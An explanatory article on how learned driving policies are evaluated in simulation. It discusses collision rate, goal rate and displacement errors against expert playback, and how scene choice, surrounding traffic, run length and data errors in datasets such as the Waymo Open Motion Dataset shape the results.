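# Evaluating learned driving policies with collision rate, goal rate and displacement error against expert playback

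## The four numbers and the test they come from

Developers of self-driving cars test driving software in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody. One common test starts with a real traffic scene recorded by a sensor-equipped car. A simulator rebuilds the scene and lets the software control one or more of the vehicles for a few seconds. Researchers then compare the result with what the human drivers did. They commonly report four numbers: how often vehicles collide, how often they reach the place the human reached, and how far they stray from the human's path, on average and at the end. Some results tables also include a row for the recorded human driving, replayed in the simulator, as a reference for the software's scores.

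### Learned policies

The software under test is a *policy*, a program that takes in what a vehicle can currently observe and returns its next driving action, usually an acceleration and a steering angle. A learned policy is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules an engineer wrote. The network can be small. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained one with about 50,000 adjustable parameters. It observes roads and vehicles within 50 metres and chooses among 91 combinations of acceleration and steering ten times a second.

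*Imitation learning* trains a network on recordings of people driving. Each recorded moment pairs what the driver could observe with what the driver did, and training adjusts the network until it gives the driver's action a high probability. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning* (BC), treats each moment as a separate example, so the network's mistakes during training never affect the situations it sees next.

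*Reinforcement learning* can work without human examples. The designer specifies a reward, the network tries actions in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Cornelisse and colleagues used a simple reward, in which a vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for colliding and 0.75 for leaving the road. They trained by *self-play*, in which copies of a single network drive all the vehicles in the scene, so the surrounding traffic improves as the network does. At first the vehicles move at random and crash constantly. After a day of training on one graphics processor, nearly all of them reach their destinations.

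Such a reward does not depend on whether the network drives like a person. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that nothing in self-play makes vehicles favor one side of the road. The vehicles may also pass much closer to each other than human comfort and reaction times would allow, since every driver in training is a copy of the same network. A policy can therefore avoid collisions and reach its goals in traffic made up of its copies, yet drive in a way no human would expect. Measuring the policy's distance from the human's path is one way to detect this.

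### From a recording to a test

A *log* is the recorded positions of all road users in a real traffic scene. Many of the tests discussed here use logs from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), a public collection from the self-driving company Waymo. To build it, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, searched a far larger body of driving data for merges, unprotected turns and other moments when road users have to respond to one another. They kept more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, totalling over 570 hours, from six US cities. Ten times a second, a log gives the position, size, heading and velocity of each road user that the car's sensors picked up. A flag marks missing measurements, for instance when a lorry blocked the view. Each scene also has a map of lanes, road edges, crosswalks and stop signs.

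Ettinger and colleagues cut the 20-second scenes into windows of 9.1 seconds, or 91 time steps. Each window with its map is a *scenario*, a single test case. One run of a policy through a scenario is a *rollout*.

A test can use the scenario in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, the vehicle and the rest of the scene follow the recording whatever the policy does. At each step the policy proposes an action or a path, and the researcher compares the proposal with what the human did. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions move the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position changes what the policy observes next. For example, a slight steering error leaves the car half a metre to the left, where the view differs from anything in the training data, so the next action may be slightly worse.

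Open-loop and closed-loop scores can differ widely. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained a behaviour-cloning policy on 30 minutes of driving until it matched the recorded actions with 97 to 99% accuracy, which is an open-loop score. In closed loop, the same policy brought 73% of the sensor-carrying cars to their destinations, and only 51% of vehicles picked at random. Part of the shortfall comes from the grid of 651 actions the policy had to choose from. Even the human's own actions, once rounded to that grid, got the car to its destination just 78% of the time. Rounding errors add up in the same way as the policy's errors. They are too small to notice in any one step, but each step starts from where the previous one ended.

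The four numbers, for a closed-loop rollout, are these:

- The *collision rate* is the share of vehicles, or in some papers of scenarios, with at least one contact.
- The *goal rate* is the share of tested vehicles that reach the end point of the human's recorded path, within a set tolerance and time limit.
- The *average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between where the vehicle is and where the human was at the same moment.
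- The *final displacement error* (FDE) is that same distance at the last time step for which the log has a valid position.

Collision rate and goal rate measure whether the driving succeeded, while ADE and FDE measure, in metres, how closely it matched the human's. Researchers also compute displacement errors in open loop to score forecasts of where traffic will go, so a figure in metres is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

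### The Nocturne benchmark

In *Nocturne*, Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) report all four numbers in one table, along with a human reference row. The benchmark's main challenge is to develop policies that reach the same final states as the human drivers while keeping the collision rate at 0%, and a secondary challenge is to follow human-like paths.

Nocturne is a two-dimensional simulator that represents traffic as rectangles on a map. Instead of camera images, the policy receives a list of the objects a driver could plausibly see, which are those inside a cone 120 degrees wide and 80 metres deep that no other vehicle hides. Without images to produce, the simulator can run over 2,000 steps a second. This speed matters because training can take billions of steps.

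The scenes come from WOMD. Vinitsky and colleagues started with 487,004 nine-second snippets and dropped every one with traffic lights, because the recording car often recorded too few of the lights to show which were red. That left 134,453 snippets, mostly of roundabouts, junctions without signals, arterial roads and parking lots. They also removed pedestrians and cyclists, whose movements are hard to model, and kept only the vehicles present at the first time step, so that no car would suddenly appear in front of another partway through.

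In a rollout, every vehicle follows its recording for the first second, which gives the policy a short history to work from. The policy then takes over for the remaining eight seconds, or 80 steps of a tenth of a second. It controls up to 20 vehicles that have to move to reach their end point, chosen at random if there are more. All other vehicles keep following their recordings. The policy is given each controlled vehicle's goal, which is the position, speed and heading at which the human driver's recording ended. A vehicle is removed from the scene when it reaches its goal or hits another vehicle or the edge of the road. The time limit is essential to the difficulty because, as Vinitsky and colleagues remark, a policy could otherwise solve every scene by creeping forward.

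They tested two policies. The first learned by asynchronous proximal policy optimisation (APPO), a reinforcement-learning method, with a single shared policy driving all the controlled vehicles, as in self-play. It trained on 10,000 scenes for 3 billion steps, which took about two days. Its reward combined a bonus for reaching the goal with small rewards along the way for getting closer to the goal's position, speed and heading. The second learned by behaviour cloning from 1,000 scenes. Both then drove in the same 200 scenes, drawn at random from the validation set, which is not used for training.

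| | Collision rate | Goal rate | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert playback | 4.9% | 100% | 0 m | 0 m |
| APPO (reinforcement learning) | 20.3% | 71.7% | 3.1 m | 6.1 m |
| Behaviour cloning | 38.2% | 25.3% | 5.6 m | 9.2 m |

Vinitsky and colleagues also give margins for the two policies. None exceeds 0.8 percentage points or 0.3 metres, so the chance variation these margins measure does not explain the gaps between the rows.

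*Expert playback*, the reference row, runs the recorded human trajectories through the simulator and scores them like a policy's. Three of its four entries are fixed in advance, because the goal is defined as the place where the human ended up and the distance between the human's path and itself is zero. Only the collision rate is a real measurement. Roughly one vehicle in twenty collides within eight seconds, although the real drivers almost certainly crashed far less often, so the human reference misses the benchmark's own target of 0%. Labelling errors in the log are an obvious possible cause. Until someone works out how many of these collisions are real, it is also hard to tell how much of a policy's collision rate is due to the policy itself.

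The APPO policy collides about four times as often as the playback and gets 71.7% of its vehicles to their goals. Since a collision removes a vehicle from the scene, no vehicle should count as both a collision and an arrival. If so, the remaining 8% neither crashed nor arrived before time ran out. The playback's collision and goal rates add up to 104.9%, though, so the removal rule cannot have applied there in the same way. An APPO vehicle is on average 3.1 metres from where the human was, and 6.1 metres away at the end, which is more than the length of a typical car. For these two distances, Vinitsky and colleagues let vehicles drive on after a collision or an arrival instead of removing them. The policy mostly failed where it had to wait for another vehicle or merge with traffic.

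Behaviour cloning does worse than APPO on every measure. Only a quarter of its vehicles arrive and 38.2% collide, which by the same arithmetic leaves more than a third that did neither. Surprisingly, the cloned policy also strayed further from human paths than APPO did, even though it was trained to copy people and APPO was trained on reward. This is partly because small errors accumulate in closed loop, and partly because APPO's reward encouraged the policy to approach the human's final position, which kept at least the end of its path close to the human's. The two rows don't show how well imitation works in general, because the cloning runs lasted three hours and APPO's lasted two days, although the cloned policy also had a wider field of view than the benchmark's rules allow.

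The table is out of date as a measure of what policies can do. On held-out WOMD scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) reported a goal rate of 99.8% and a collision rate of 0.44%. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reported 99.72% and 2.25% in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. Both studies used simulators and rules different from Nocturne's.

### Two uses of the same recording

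These tests use recordings in two ways, and the names are easy to confuse. In *expert playback*, the recording moves the tested vehicle, so the score is for the human. In *replayed traffic*, a policy drives the tested vehicle while the recording moves the surrounding ones, so the score is for the policy.

| Kind of test | What moves the tested vehicle | What moves the others |
|---|---|---|
| Expert playback in Nocturne | its recording | their recordings |
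| Policy in replayed traffic | the policy | their recordings |
| Policy in self-play | the policy | copies of the policy |
| Expert playback in reacting traffic | its recording | a traffic model |

The bottom row is a real case. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) includes a reference row called "Expert demo", in which one vehicle follows its recording while the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the others. IDM is a simple set of rules that make each car speed up or brake according to its own speed and the gap to the car ahead. The human reference collided in 0.61% of cases, with an ADE of zero. So a test can have a human reference row without replaying the traffic around the human-driven vehicle.

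The labels in published tables do not reliably show whether a recording moved the tested vehicle or the surrounding traffic. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), the column headed "Expert" refers to the traffic and gives scores for policies that drove among recorded vehicles. *DriverGym* (Kothari, Perone and colleagues, 2021) calls the same arrangement "log replay". In nuPlan, another driving benchmark, log replay moves the surrounding traffic in one closed-loop mode and the tested vehicle itself in open-loop mode (*Sequence of Expert*, 2025). It is therefore safest to check, for any score, what moved the tested vehicle and what moved everything else.

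Replayed vehicles do not react to the policy being tested. If the policy brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind it does not slow down and may run into it. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) regard some collisions of this kind as effectively unavoidable, and they separately count the ones that the tested vehicle caused. Such collisions cannot explain the 4.9% collision rate for expert playback in Nocturne, because every vehicle there follows its own recording, and the recorded drivers had already braked and steered for one another on the real road.

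## Choosing the scenes, the surrounding traffic and the length of the run

Distelzweig and colleagues ran one self-play policy through the same 1,000 scenes several times, changing only the traffic around it. The policy caused a collision in 0.5% of runs among copies of itself and in 21.2% of runs among replayed vehicles. Choices about the test setup can affect the results as much as the policy does, so a reader needs to know them to interpret any of the four numbers.

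### Random or interaction-rich scenes

The simplest choice is a random draw from scenes that the policy did not see in training. Using new scenes matters because a policy may collide more often in them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained a self-play policy on 200 scenes. When it drove among copies of itself, its collision rate was 4.0% in those scenes and 8.9% in 10,000 others. The collision rate on a random draw estimates the rate for the whole dataset, but not for everyday driving, because WOMD over-represents merges and turns.

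Even in this selected dataset, only about 25% of vehicles had a path that crossed another vehicle's. Vinitsky and colleagues measured this for Nocturne by drawing each vehicle's recorded path as a line on the map and counting where it met the lines of other vehicles. The count includes merges and four-way stops, but it misses two oncoming cars that turn left at the same time without their paths meeting, and it can wrongly include a car that is only following another. Although the count is crude, the goal rate fell steeply and the collision rate rose sharply as crossings increased.

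Most vehicles in randomly chosen scenes have paths that cross no other vehicle's, so an average over those scenes can understate how badly a policy handles other drivers. Cornelisse and Vinitsky compared ordinary self-play with self-play that included a penalty for departing from human driving. Over all vehicles in replayed traffic, the ordinary policy had a collision rate of 24.2% and the penalised policy 10.1%. For vehicles with at least one crossing, the ordinary policy's rate was between 40% and 65%, while the penalised policy's rate stayed roughly level regardless of the number of crossings.

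In their 2026 study of self-play with human data, Cornelisse and colleagues built a harder test from the 200 scenes, out of 10,000 held-out scenes, in which the recording car's path crossed other paths most often. They ran each policy ten times through each scene. They trained their own policies by self-play, with a penalty for departing from a small imitation policy that had learned from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving. For comparison, they tested SMART, an imitation model trained on the full WOMD training set, or about 52 days of driving. The table gives the share of runs in replayed traffic in which the tested car caused a collision.

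| Policy | 10,000 random scenes | 200 interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Self-play with 3 hours | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Self-play with 30 hours | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| SMART | 1.6% | 2.7% |

In the harder scenes, the policies of Cornelisse and colleagues keep the same lead on at-fault collisions only over plain self-play, although the researchers write that they keep it over the others too. The 30-minute policy caused fewer than half as many collisions as SMART in random scenes, but about as many in the interactive ones. SMART remains far behind at reaching the goal without a collision or leaving the road, which it did in 43% of interactive runs, against 93% for the 30-minute policy. The stated margins of about 0.4 points on these rates are what 2,000 independent runs would give, but ten runs through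 the same scene are unlikely to be independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Some of the extra collisions may be unavoidable, because a replayed car sometimes cuts into the tested car's lane and leaves it no room. But the policies with 30 minutes or more of human data also caused collisions in 2.2% to 3.6% of runs when the surrounding cars followed IDM and could brake, so unresponsive traffic is probably not the only reason these scenes are hard.

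Distelzweig and colleagues went further than counting crossings when they built their benchmark, BehaviorBench. Their motive was that a simple program that follows its lane and checks for collisions already scores well on Val14, a widely used set of scenes from the nuPlan benchmark. They gave each scene in the WOMD validation set an interactivity score between 0 and 1:

$$S = \lambda \sum_i w_i \cdot \min\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\, 1\right)$$

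Each $c_i$ measures one kind of difficulty, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\tau_i$ is the value at which it receives that weight in full. The number of vehicles whose paths cross that of the tested vehicle has the largest weight, 0.30. It receives the full weight at four vehicles, so a car that crosses two paths receives 0.15. The number of time steps in which the tested vehicle is less than three seconds from a collision has a weight of 0.20. Changes in acceleration and in steering near other vehicles have weights of 0.15 each, and the number of road users within 40 metres and the distance to the goal have weights of 0.10 each. The factor $\lambda$ is 1 if reaching the goal requires a turn or a lane change, and 0.5 if it does not.

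*Interactive1k* contains the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes left after excluding those with fewer than three road users or a goal less than 10 metres away. *Random1k* contains 1,000 scenes drawn uniformly at random from the same validation set.

The choice between the two sets can reverse a ranking. Distelzweig and colleagues compared a self-play policy trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with PDM, a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. PDM considers 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds and picks the best. It beat the PPO policy in all eight kinds of traffic on Random1k but lost in all eight on Interactive1k. Part of this reversal follows from the selection rule, because PDM cannot change lanes and the factor $\lambda$ favours scenes in which reaching the goal takes a turn or a lane change. The result still shows a real weakness of PDM, but a different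 definition of "interactive" could have produced a smaller gap.

Another way to find hard scenes is to take those in which a particular planner did worst, as the nuPlan test set Test14-Hard does with PDM. Distelzweig and colleagues object that this builds one planner's weaknesses into the benchmark. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), which describes nuPlan, instead sorts scenes into 73 types using features such as vehicle speed, so that researchers can see which situations cause trouble. For a general comparison, it makes sense to report both a random set and an interactive set, because the random set shows how common failures are in the data and the interactive set leaves more room for policies to differ.

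### What drives the surrounding traffic

*Replayed traffic* is the closest to real human behaviour, as long as the tested car stays near its recorded path. It tests whether a policy can fit in with human drivers who will not make way for it. Karnchanachari and colleagues note that the simulation quickly diverges from reality once the policy departs from what the recorded driver did. Replay also hides failures that occur only when other drivers react to the tested car, such as two drivers who each keep waiting for the other.

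*IDM traffic* does react. In BehaviorBench, each IDM car follows the centre of its lane, accelerates towards 15 metres per second and tries to stay at least a metre and about a second and a half behind the car in front. Karnchanachari and colleagues use IDM in nuPlan because it reduces false collisions and lets scenes run for longer. Its weakness is that the cars all follow the same rule. The formula has no term for a driver who pushes in from the side, and a policy can learn to exploit such predictable traffic.

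*Self-play traffic*, made up of copies of the tested policy, tests whether those copies can drive safely around each other. A high collision rate clearly indicates a problem, but a low rate is little evidence of how the policy would interact with other drivers.

*Learned traffic* comes from a separately trained network. BehaviorBench includes SMART, which predicts the movement of all road users half a second at a time. It also includes a self-play network that takes its reward weights as an input, so changing them makes it drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. On a standard measure of resemblance to human driving, SMART scored 0.74 on Interactive1k, against 0.67 for IDM and 0.80 for the recordings. But learned drivers make mistakes of their own. Distelzweig and colleagues saw an aggressive one in the wrong lane and a normal one that failed to complete a left turn. They regard such behaviour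 as a useful stress test, though it makes the cause of a collision harder to establish.

The next table shows how policies scored on Interactive1k in four kinds of traffic. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a run scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal.

| Tested policy | PPO traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (self-play) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
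| SMART (imitation) | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| PDM (rules) | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| IDM (rules) | 20.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 |

The PPO policy leads in every column, but its lead over SMART shrinks from 26 points among copies of itself to about one point in replayed traffic. Someone who tested only in replay would conclude that the two are equally good. SMART gets its own best score in replayed traffic, as one would expect of a model that learned from recordings. The IDM planner scores lower among IDM cars than among PPO or SMART cars. These results therefore show no sign of the unfair advantage that Karnchanachari and colleagues suspected IDM traffic gives an IDM-based planner because both rest on the same assumptions.

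With replayed traffic, the PPO policy's at-fault collision rate rose from 0.5% to 21.2%, while PDM's rose from 0.9% to 3.1%. Replayed cars never yield, which can raise both rates, but only the PPO policy had habits from self-play. This suggests that those habits account for most of its increase. The comparison is imperfect because PDM reached its goal in only 21% of the replayed runs and so had fewer chances to hit anyone.

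Distelzweig and colleagues trained the PPO policy through self-play for 100 billion steps, counted over all vehicles, and tested it at intervals. At-fault collisions stayed close to zero when the other vehicles ran the same policy. In IDM traffic they stayed about ten times as frequent and did not fall steadily with more training. The gap was even wider with a more elaborate reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping.

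Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, started from a self-play policy that had practised many driving styles, again for 100 billion steps. Another billion steps of ordinary self-play raised its average Interactive1k score over eight kinds of traffic only from 58.5 to 58.7. When they instead used the billion steps to go back to a point before each failure, let the policy retry in another style and train it on the retries that worked, the average rose to 66.6, with 73.5 in PPO traffic and 63.5 in replay. Even before this extra training, the policy had scored 60.6 among copies of itself and 55.7 in replay, a drop of 5 points compared with 21 for Distelzweig and colleagues' PPO policy. The variety of the training seems to have helped more than the number of steps.

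Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) show that a change of traffic can push policies in opposite directions. These are rates for all collisions, whoever was at fault:

| Policy | Self-play traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| SMART | 6.1% | 4.4% |

Both self-play policies do worse when the surrounding traffic isn't made up of their own copies, while SMART does better. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that SMART never trained among drivers that respond to it. They also trained policies in replayed traffic, and those caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of replayed runs but in 0.8% to 1.2% of cases in self-play. Policies tend to do best in the kind of traffic they trained in, so testing them only in that traffic will overstate how well they drive.

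The columns of this last table differ in which road users they cover as well as in the traffic. The self-play column averages over every road user the policy controls, whereas the replay column covers only the recording car. SMART left the road in 53.5% of cases in self-play and 1.1% in replay, and much of that difference may come from which road users it was driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's 2024 comparison isolates the effect of traffic better, because their replay test picked its vehicle at random from the same scenes. Their ordinary self-play policy had a collision rate of 8.9% among its copies and 27.3% in replay, while the version with a human penalty had rates of 6.4% and 14.7%.

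### Which vehicles the policy drives

A researcher can have the policy drive every vehicle in the scene, one vehicle picked at random, or the recording car. The recording car has the most accurate path, because its sensors had to reconstruct the other vehicles' paths from a distance. The choice of vehicle can change the result considerably. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's behaviour-cloning policy had a collision rate of 4.0% when it drove recording cars and 10.5% when it drove vehicles picked at random. But tests with only the recording car use a single fleet with trained drivers, and cover less of the variety in the data.

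The number of vehicles tested per scene also affects how much each scene counts. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's scenes held between 1 and 58 vehicles. If every vehicle contributes equally to an average, a scene with 40 tested vehicles counts 40 times as much as a scene with one. Testing one vehicle per scene gives all scenes the same weight, but the results vary more by chance. To reduce that variation, Cornelisse and Vinitsky ran each scene 15 times with randomly chosen vehicles.

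Most tests exclude some vehicles. A parked car is already at its goal, so counting it would raise the goal rate and probably lower the collision rate even though the policy did no driving. Nocturne therefore leaves out vehicles that never exceed 0.05 metres per second or that start within 0.2 metres of their goal. Vinitsky and colleagues also found that about 3% of vehicles could reach their goals only by crossing a road edge, usually because the map lacked a gap that existed in reality. They let these vehicles follow their recordings. They removed another 2% that overlapped something at the start, often in parking lots. Such exclusions are reasonable, but papers that apply different ones measure different populations of vehicles.

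Evaluators need to decide separately how to simulate pedestrians and cyclists. BehaviorBench and nuPlan replay their recorded motion even when the surrounding cars react. Karnchanachari and colleagues explain that the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists is often uncooperative and hard to model. A replayed pedestrian may therefore walk into the side of a stopped car, even in a test with "reactive traffic".

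### How long a run can last

Tests on WOMD usually last eight or nine seconds because the recordings do. After a recording ends, there are no more positions for the replayed vehicles to follow or human positions to compare with. The goal is the last position where the sensors detected the human driver. For many vehicles, this was well before the ninth second because the recording car could no longer detect them. Tests without replayed vehicles can last longer. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their policies in 15-second episodes on nine-second scenes, which was possible because the policy drove every road user.

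A longer run gives a policy more opportunity to make a mistake and to recover from one. In replayed traffic, it also gives the tested car more time to drift from its recorded position, so the surrounding cars fit the situation less and less. Short runs, however, count hesitation as failure. On Interactive1k, 23.1% of the runs by Wei and colleagues' starting policy timed out, and 3.8% ended in an at-fault collision. Nine seconds is too short to distinguish a cautious policy that would have moved off in the tenth second from one that is stuck for good.

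### After a contact or an arrival

Like Nocturne, BehaviorBench removes surrounding vehicles when they collide or reach their goals. It ends the whole run when the tested car reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road. Removing vehicles at their goals is partly necessary because the log contains no destinations beyond them. Distelzweig and colleagues also do this to compensate for the lack of traffic lights and stop signs in their simulator.

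When a policy drives every vehicle, removing cars that crash early leaves emptier roads for the rest, because the crashed cars don't block the lane. Removing cars at the goal also shortens the run for fast drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues' plain self-play policy finished its drives in 3.8 seconds on average, while their policies with human data took 6.4 seconds. A collision rate per run does not correct for the fact that the faster policy spent about 40% less time on the road in each run, so it had less time to be hit.

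A simulator can instead stop a vehicle where it crashes or reaches its goal. A wreck then remains an obstacle, as it would on a real road, but a car stopped at its goal in the middle of a lane may cause collisions unrelated to how well anyone drove.

The remaining option is to let the vehicle drive on, as Vinitsky and colleagues did when they measured ADE and FDE. In one experiment, the average FDE rose from 6.1 to 12.6 metres when they stopped requiring the policy to match the human's final speed. They attribute this to vehicles passing the goal too fast and then trying to turn back to it, a situation that training had never covered. Much of that FDE reflects what the policy did after it had finished its task.

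### Settings to report

The table lists the settings that researchers should report with a published result and gives their values for two benchmarks. If they run a scene more than once, they should also report the number of runs and whether the policy always takes its most probable action, as in Wei and colleagues' tests, or samples from its action probabilities.

| Setting | Nocturne | BehaviorBench |
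|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 200 random validation scenes without traffic lights | 1,000 interactive and 1,000 random validation scenes |
| Surrounding vehicles | copies of the policy, with replay for the rest | eight kinds of traffic, including IDM, SMART and replay |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | absent | replayed |
| Tested vehicles | up to 20 per scene | one per scene |
| Exclusions | parked cars, overlaps at the start, goals beyond a road edge | for Interactive1k, goals under 10 m away and scenes with fewer than three road users |
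| Length | 1 s of warm-up, then 8 s | up to 9.1 s in Wei and colleagues' runs |
| After a contact | vehicle disappears, except for ADE and FDE | run ends |
| At the goal | vehicle disappears, except for ADE and FDE | run ends |

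## Running expert playback as the reference

A collision rate of 3% is hard to interpret on its own. The policy may drive badly, the recording may contain errors, or the simulator may register contacts that never happened. Expert playback helps to tell these apart because people drove these cars along these paths, almost always without a crash. If the playback gets every vehicle to its goal, the task is possible. If it collides or leaves the road, the fault usually lies in the data or the simulator. Playback also provides a baseline for a policy's scores. An ADE of 0.1 metres, for example, is as good as perfect if the human's own actions produce the same error in the same simulator.

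### Two ways to play back a recording

The simpler procedure places the vehicle at its recorded position and heading at every time step, which makes the average displacement error (ADE) zero. This checks the map, the vehicle sizes and the rule for detecting contacts, but not whether a simulated car could have driven that path.

The second procedure works out which actions the human must have taken and then drives them. Every simulator has a vehicle model, a formula that computes a car's next state from its current state and an action. The evaluator solves this formula backwards. In their June 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues used a model in which an action consists of a forward movement, a sideways movement and a turn, all within a tenth of a second. Suppose the recorded car has heading $\theta$ and, by the next time step, moves $a$ metres along the map's horizontal axis and $b$ metres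 along its vertical axis. The action that reproduces this movement is then:

$$\text{forward} = a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$$

$$\text{sideways} = b\cos\theta - a\sin\theta$$

The turn is the difference between the two recorded headings.

The simulator limits these actions to what a car can physically do, such as accelerating or braking at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If the policy under test chooses from a grid of actions, the evaluator also rounds each inferred action to the nearest one on the grid. The car then starts at its recorded position and carries out the actions in order. The simulator doesn't return the car to the recorded path, so an error in one action shifts all later positions.

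Cornelisse and colleagues measured the cost of rounding in 10,240 runs of the recording car:

| | Exact actions | Rounded actions |
|---|---|---|
| ADE | 0.001 m | 0.097 m |
| Collision rate | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Off-road rate | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Route completed | 100% | 100% |

With exact actions, the car stays within about a millimetre of the human's path, so the vehicle model can reproduce human driving. The car still leaves the road in 0.8% of runs, which must be due to errors in the recording or the map, unless the human actually crossed the edge. Rounding the actions adds 0.4 percentage points to both failure rates. Nearly all of the extra displacement is sideways (0.096 metres, compared with 0.004 metres along the direction of travel), probably because a slightly wrong heading takes the car further off its path with every metre it travels.

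An extra 0.4% matters when the best policies in the same study cause collisions in only 0.6% of runs. It is not a lower limit for those policies, because a policy observes where the car is and can steer back, which a fixed list of actions can't do. The rounded playback shows how fine the grid is, and a coarse grid, such as Cornelisse and Vinitsky's, can make the playback unusable as a reference.

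*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) reports results for both procedures in the simulator of the same name, which Waymo built for WOMD. Applying the recorded changes of position directly gave the recording car a collision rate of 0.61%. Inferring acceleration and steering instead gave a collision rate of 0.62% and an ADE of 0.04 metres, and rounding those actions raised the figures to 0.67% and 0.09 metres. The choice of procedure therefore explains at most a tenth of these collisions.

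The direct procedure has a different flaw. In 4.33% of its runs, the car at some point sped up, braked or turned more sharply than Fu and colleagues' limits allow. The limits are 6 metres per second squared for acceleration and a turning radius of about 3.3 metres. The researchers set them near the largest values they found when they fitted their vehicle model to the recording cars' paths, so most of the violations probably come from jumps in the measured position. At ten measurements a second, even a six-centimetre error in one position is enough to produce an apparent acceleration of 6 metres per second squared.

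### Why the recorded drivers collide

In Nocturne, 4.9% of the played-back vehicles collide within eight seconds, which is equivalent to one collision for every 163 seconds of driving. Real drivers crash far less often than that, so nearly all of these collisions must be artefacts.

Part of the explanation is what Vinitsky and colleagues count. Their collision rate covers contact with the edge of the road as well as with other vehicles, and the recordings are much worse on the first than on the second. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, give both rates for the recorded tracks in WOMD's validation scenes:

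| Recorded track | Contact with another road user | Off the mapped road |
|---|---|---|
| Recording car | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Vehicles | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| Cyclists | 5.5% | 36.1% |
| Pedestrians | 29.9% | 85.1% |
| All road users | 3.4% | 12.6% |

If Nocturne's scenes are similar, most of its 4.9% collision rate for expert playback comes from mapped road edges. Vinitsky and colleagues' checks of the data fit this. They found that 3% of vehicles have recorded paths that cross a road edge because of labelling errors, such as gaps missing from the map, and that 2% overlap something at the start. These add up to 5%, but the match may be a coincidence, because the paper does not state whether the playback row includes these vehicles, which its policies never drive. The 3% is also a conservative count, because Vinitsky and colleagues shrank every vehicle to a sliver before checking so that small position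 errors would not register. Full-sized vehicles would touch more edges.

A small error can cause a false contact between vehicles. The simulator registers a contact whenever the rectangles representing two road users overlap. If the sensors overestimate a car's width by 20 centimetres, the simulator records a tight pass between parked cars as a crash.

Partly observed tracks also cause problems. If the sensors first picked up a car partway through the scene, it appears suddenly in the simulation, sometimes on top of another vehicle. When Sisask and colleagues reviewed 56 failures of their own policies in Waymax, 20% involved a vehicle that appeared in front of or inside the tested car. Nocturne uses only vehicles present at the start, so sudden appearances should not contribute to its 4.9%.

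In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked recorded trajectories from 5,000 randomly chosen WOMD training scenes and found that 4.2% contained at least one contact and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse considers the contacts almost certainly labelling errors, since the dataset represents normal driving, and treats both the contacts and the road departures as false positives. The figures cover only the tracks that WOMD marks as suitable for prediction, which should be cleaner than the rest.

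The off-road figure should be read with some caution, because Cornelisse does not break it down by type of road user. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' table shows how much this breakdown matters. A pedestrian on the pavement is off the road without any error in the data, and the rectangles of two people walking side by side can easily overlap. If the trajectories in the 5,000 scenes include pedestrians and cyclists, a good part of the 16.3% may be correct measurements of people who were not supposed to be on the road.

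The recording car's track is cleaner because its position comes from its own instruments and nothing hides it from view. In the table above, the recording car leaves the road about a fifth as often as vehicles in general, but its contact rate is almost two thirds of theirs. This is expected because a contact involves two rectangles, and the other car's can be misplaced even when the recording car's is accurate.

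Playback rates nevertheless differ widely even for the recording car alone:

| Test | What counts | Playback contact rate | One contact per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | vehicles in general, including contact with road edges | 4.9% in 8 s | 2.7 minutes |
| Waymax | recording car, in IDM traffic | 0.61% in 8 s | 22 minutes |
| Waymo's San Francisco data | recording car | 0.05% in 10 s | 5.6 hours |
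| Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator | recording car, exact actions | 0.0% in 9 s | no contacts reported |

The San Francisco figure comes from *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022), which played back 82,198 segments from Waymo's internal data. About 41 of them contained a contact. These segments are a random sample of city driving, whereas WOMD oversamples moments when road users come close to one another. A small measurement error is therefore more likely to make two rectangles overlap in WOMD.

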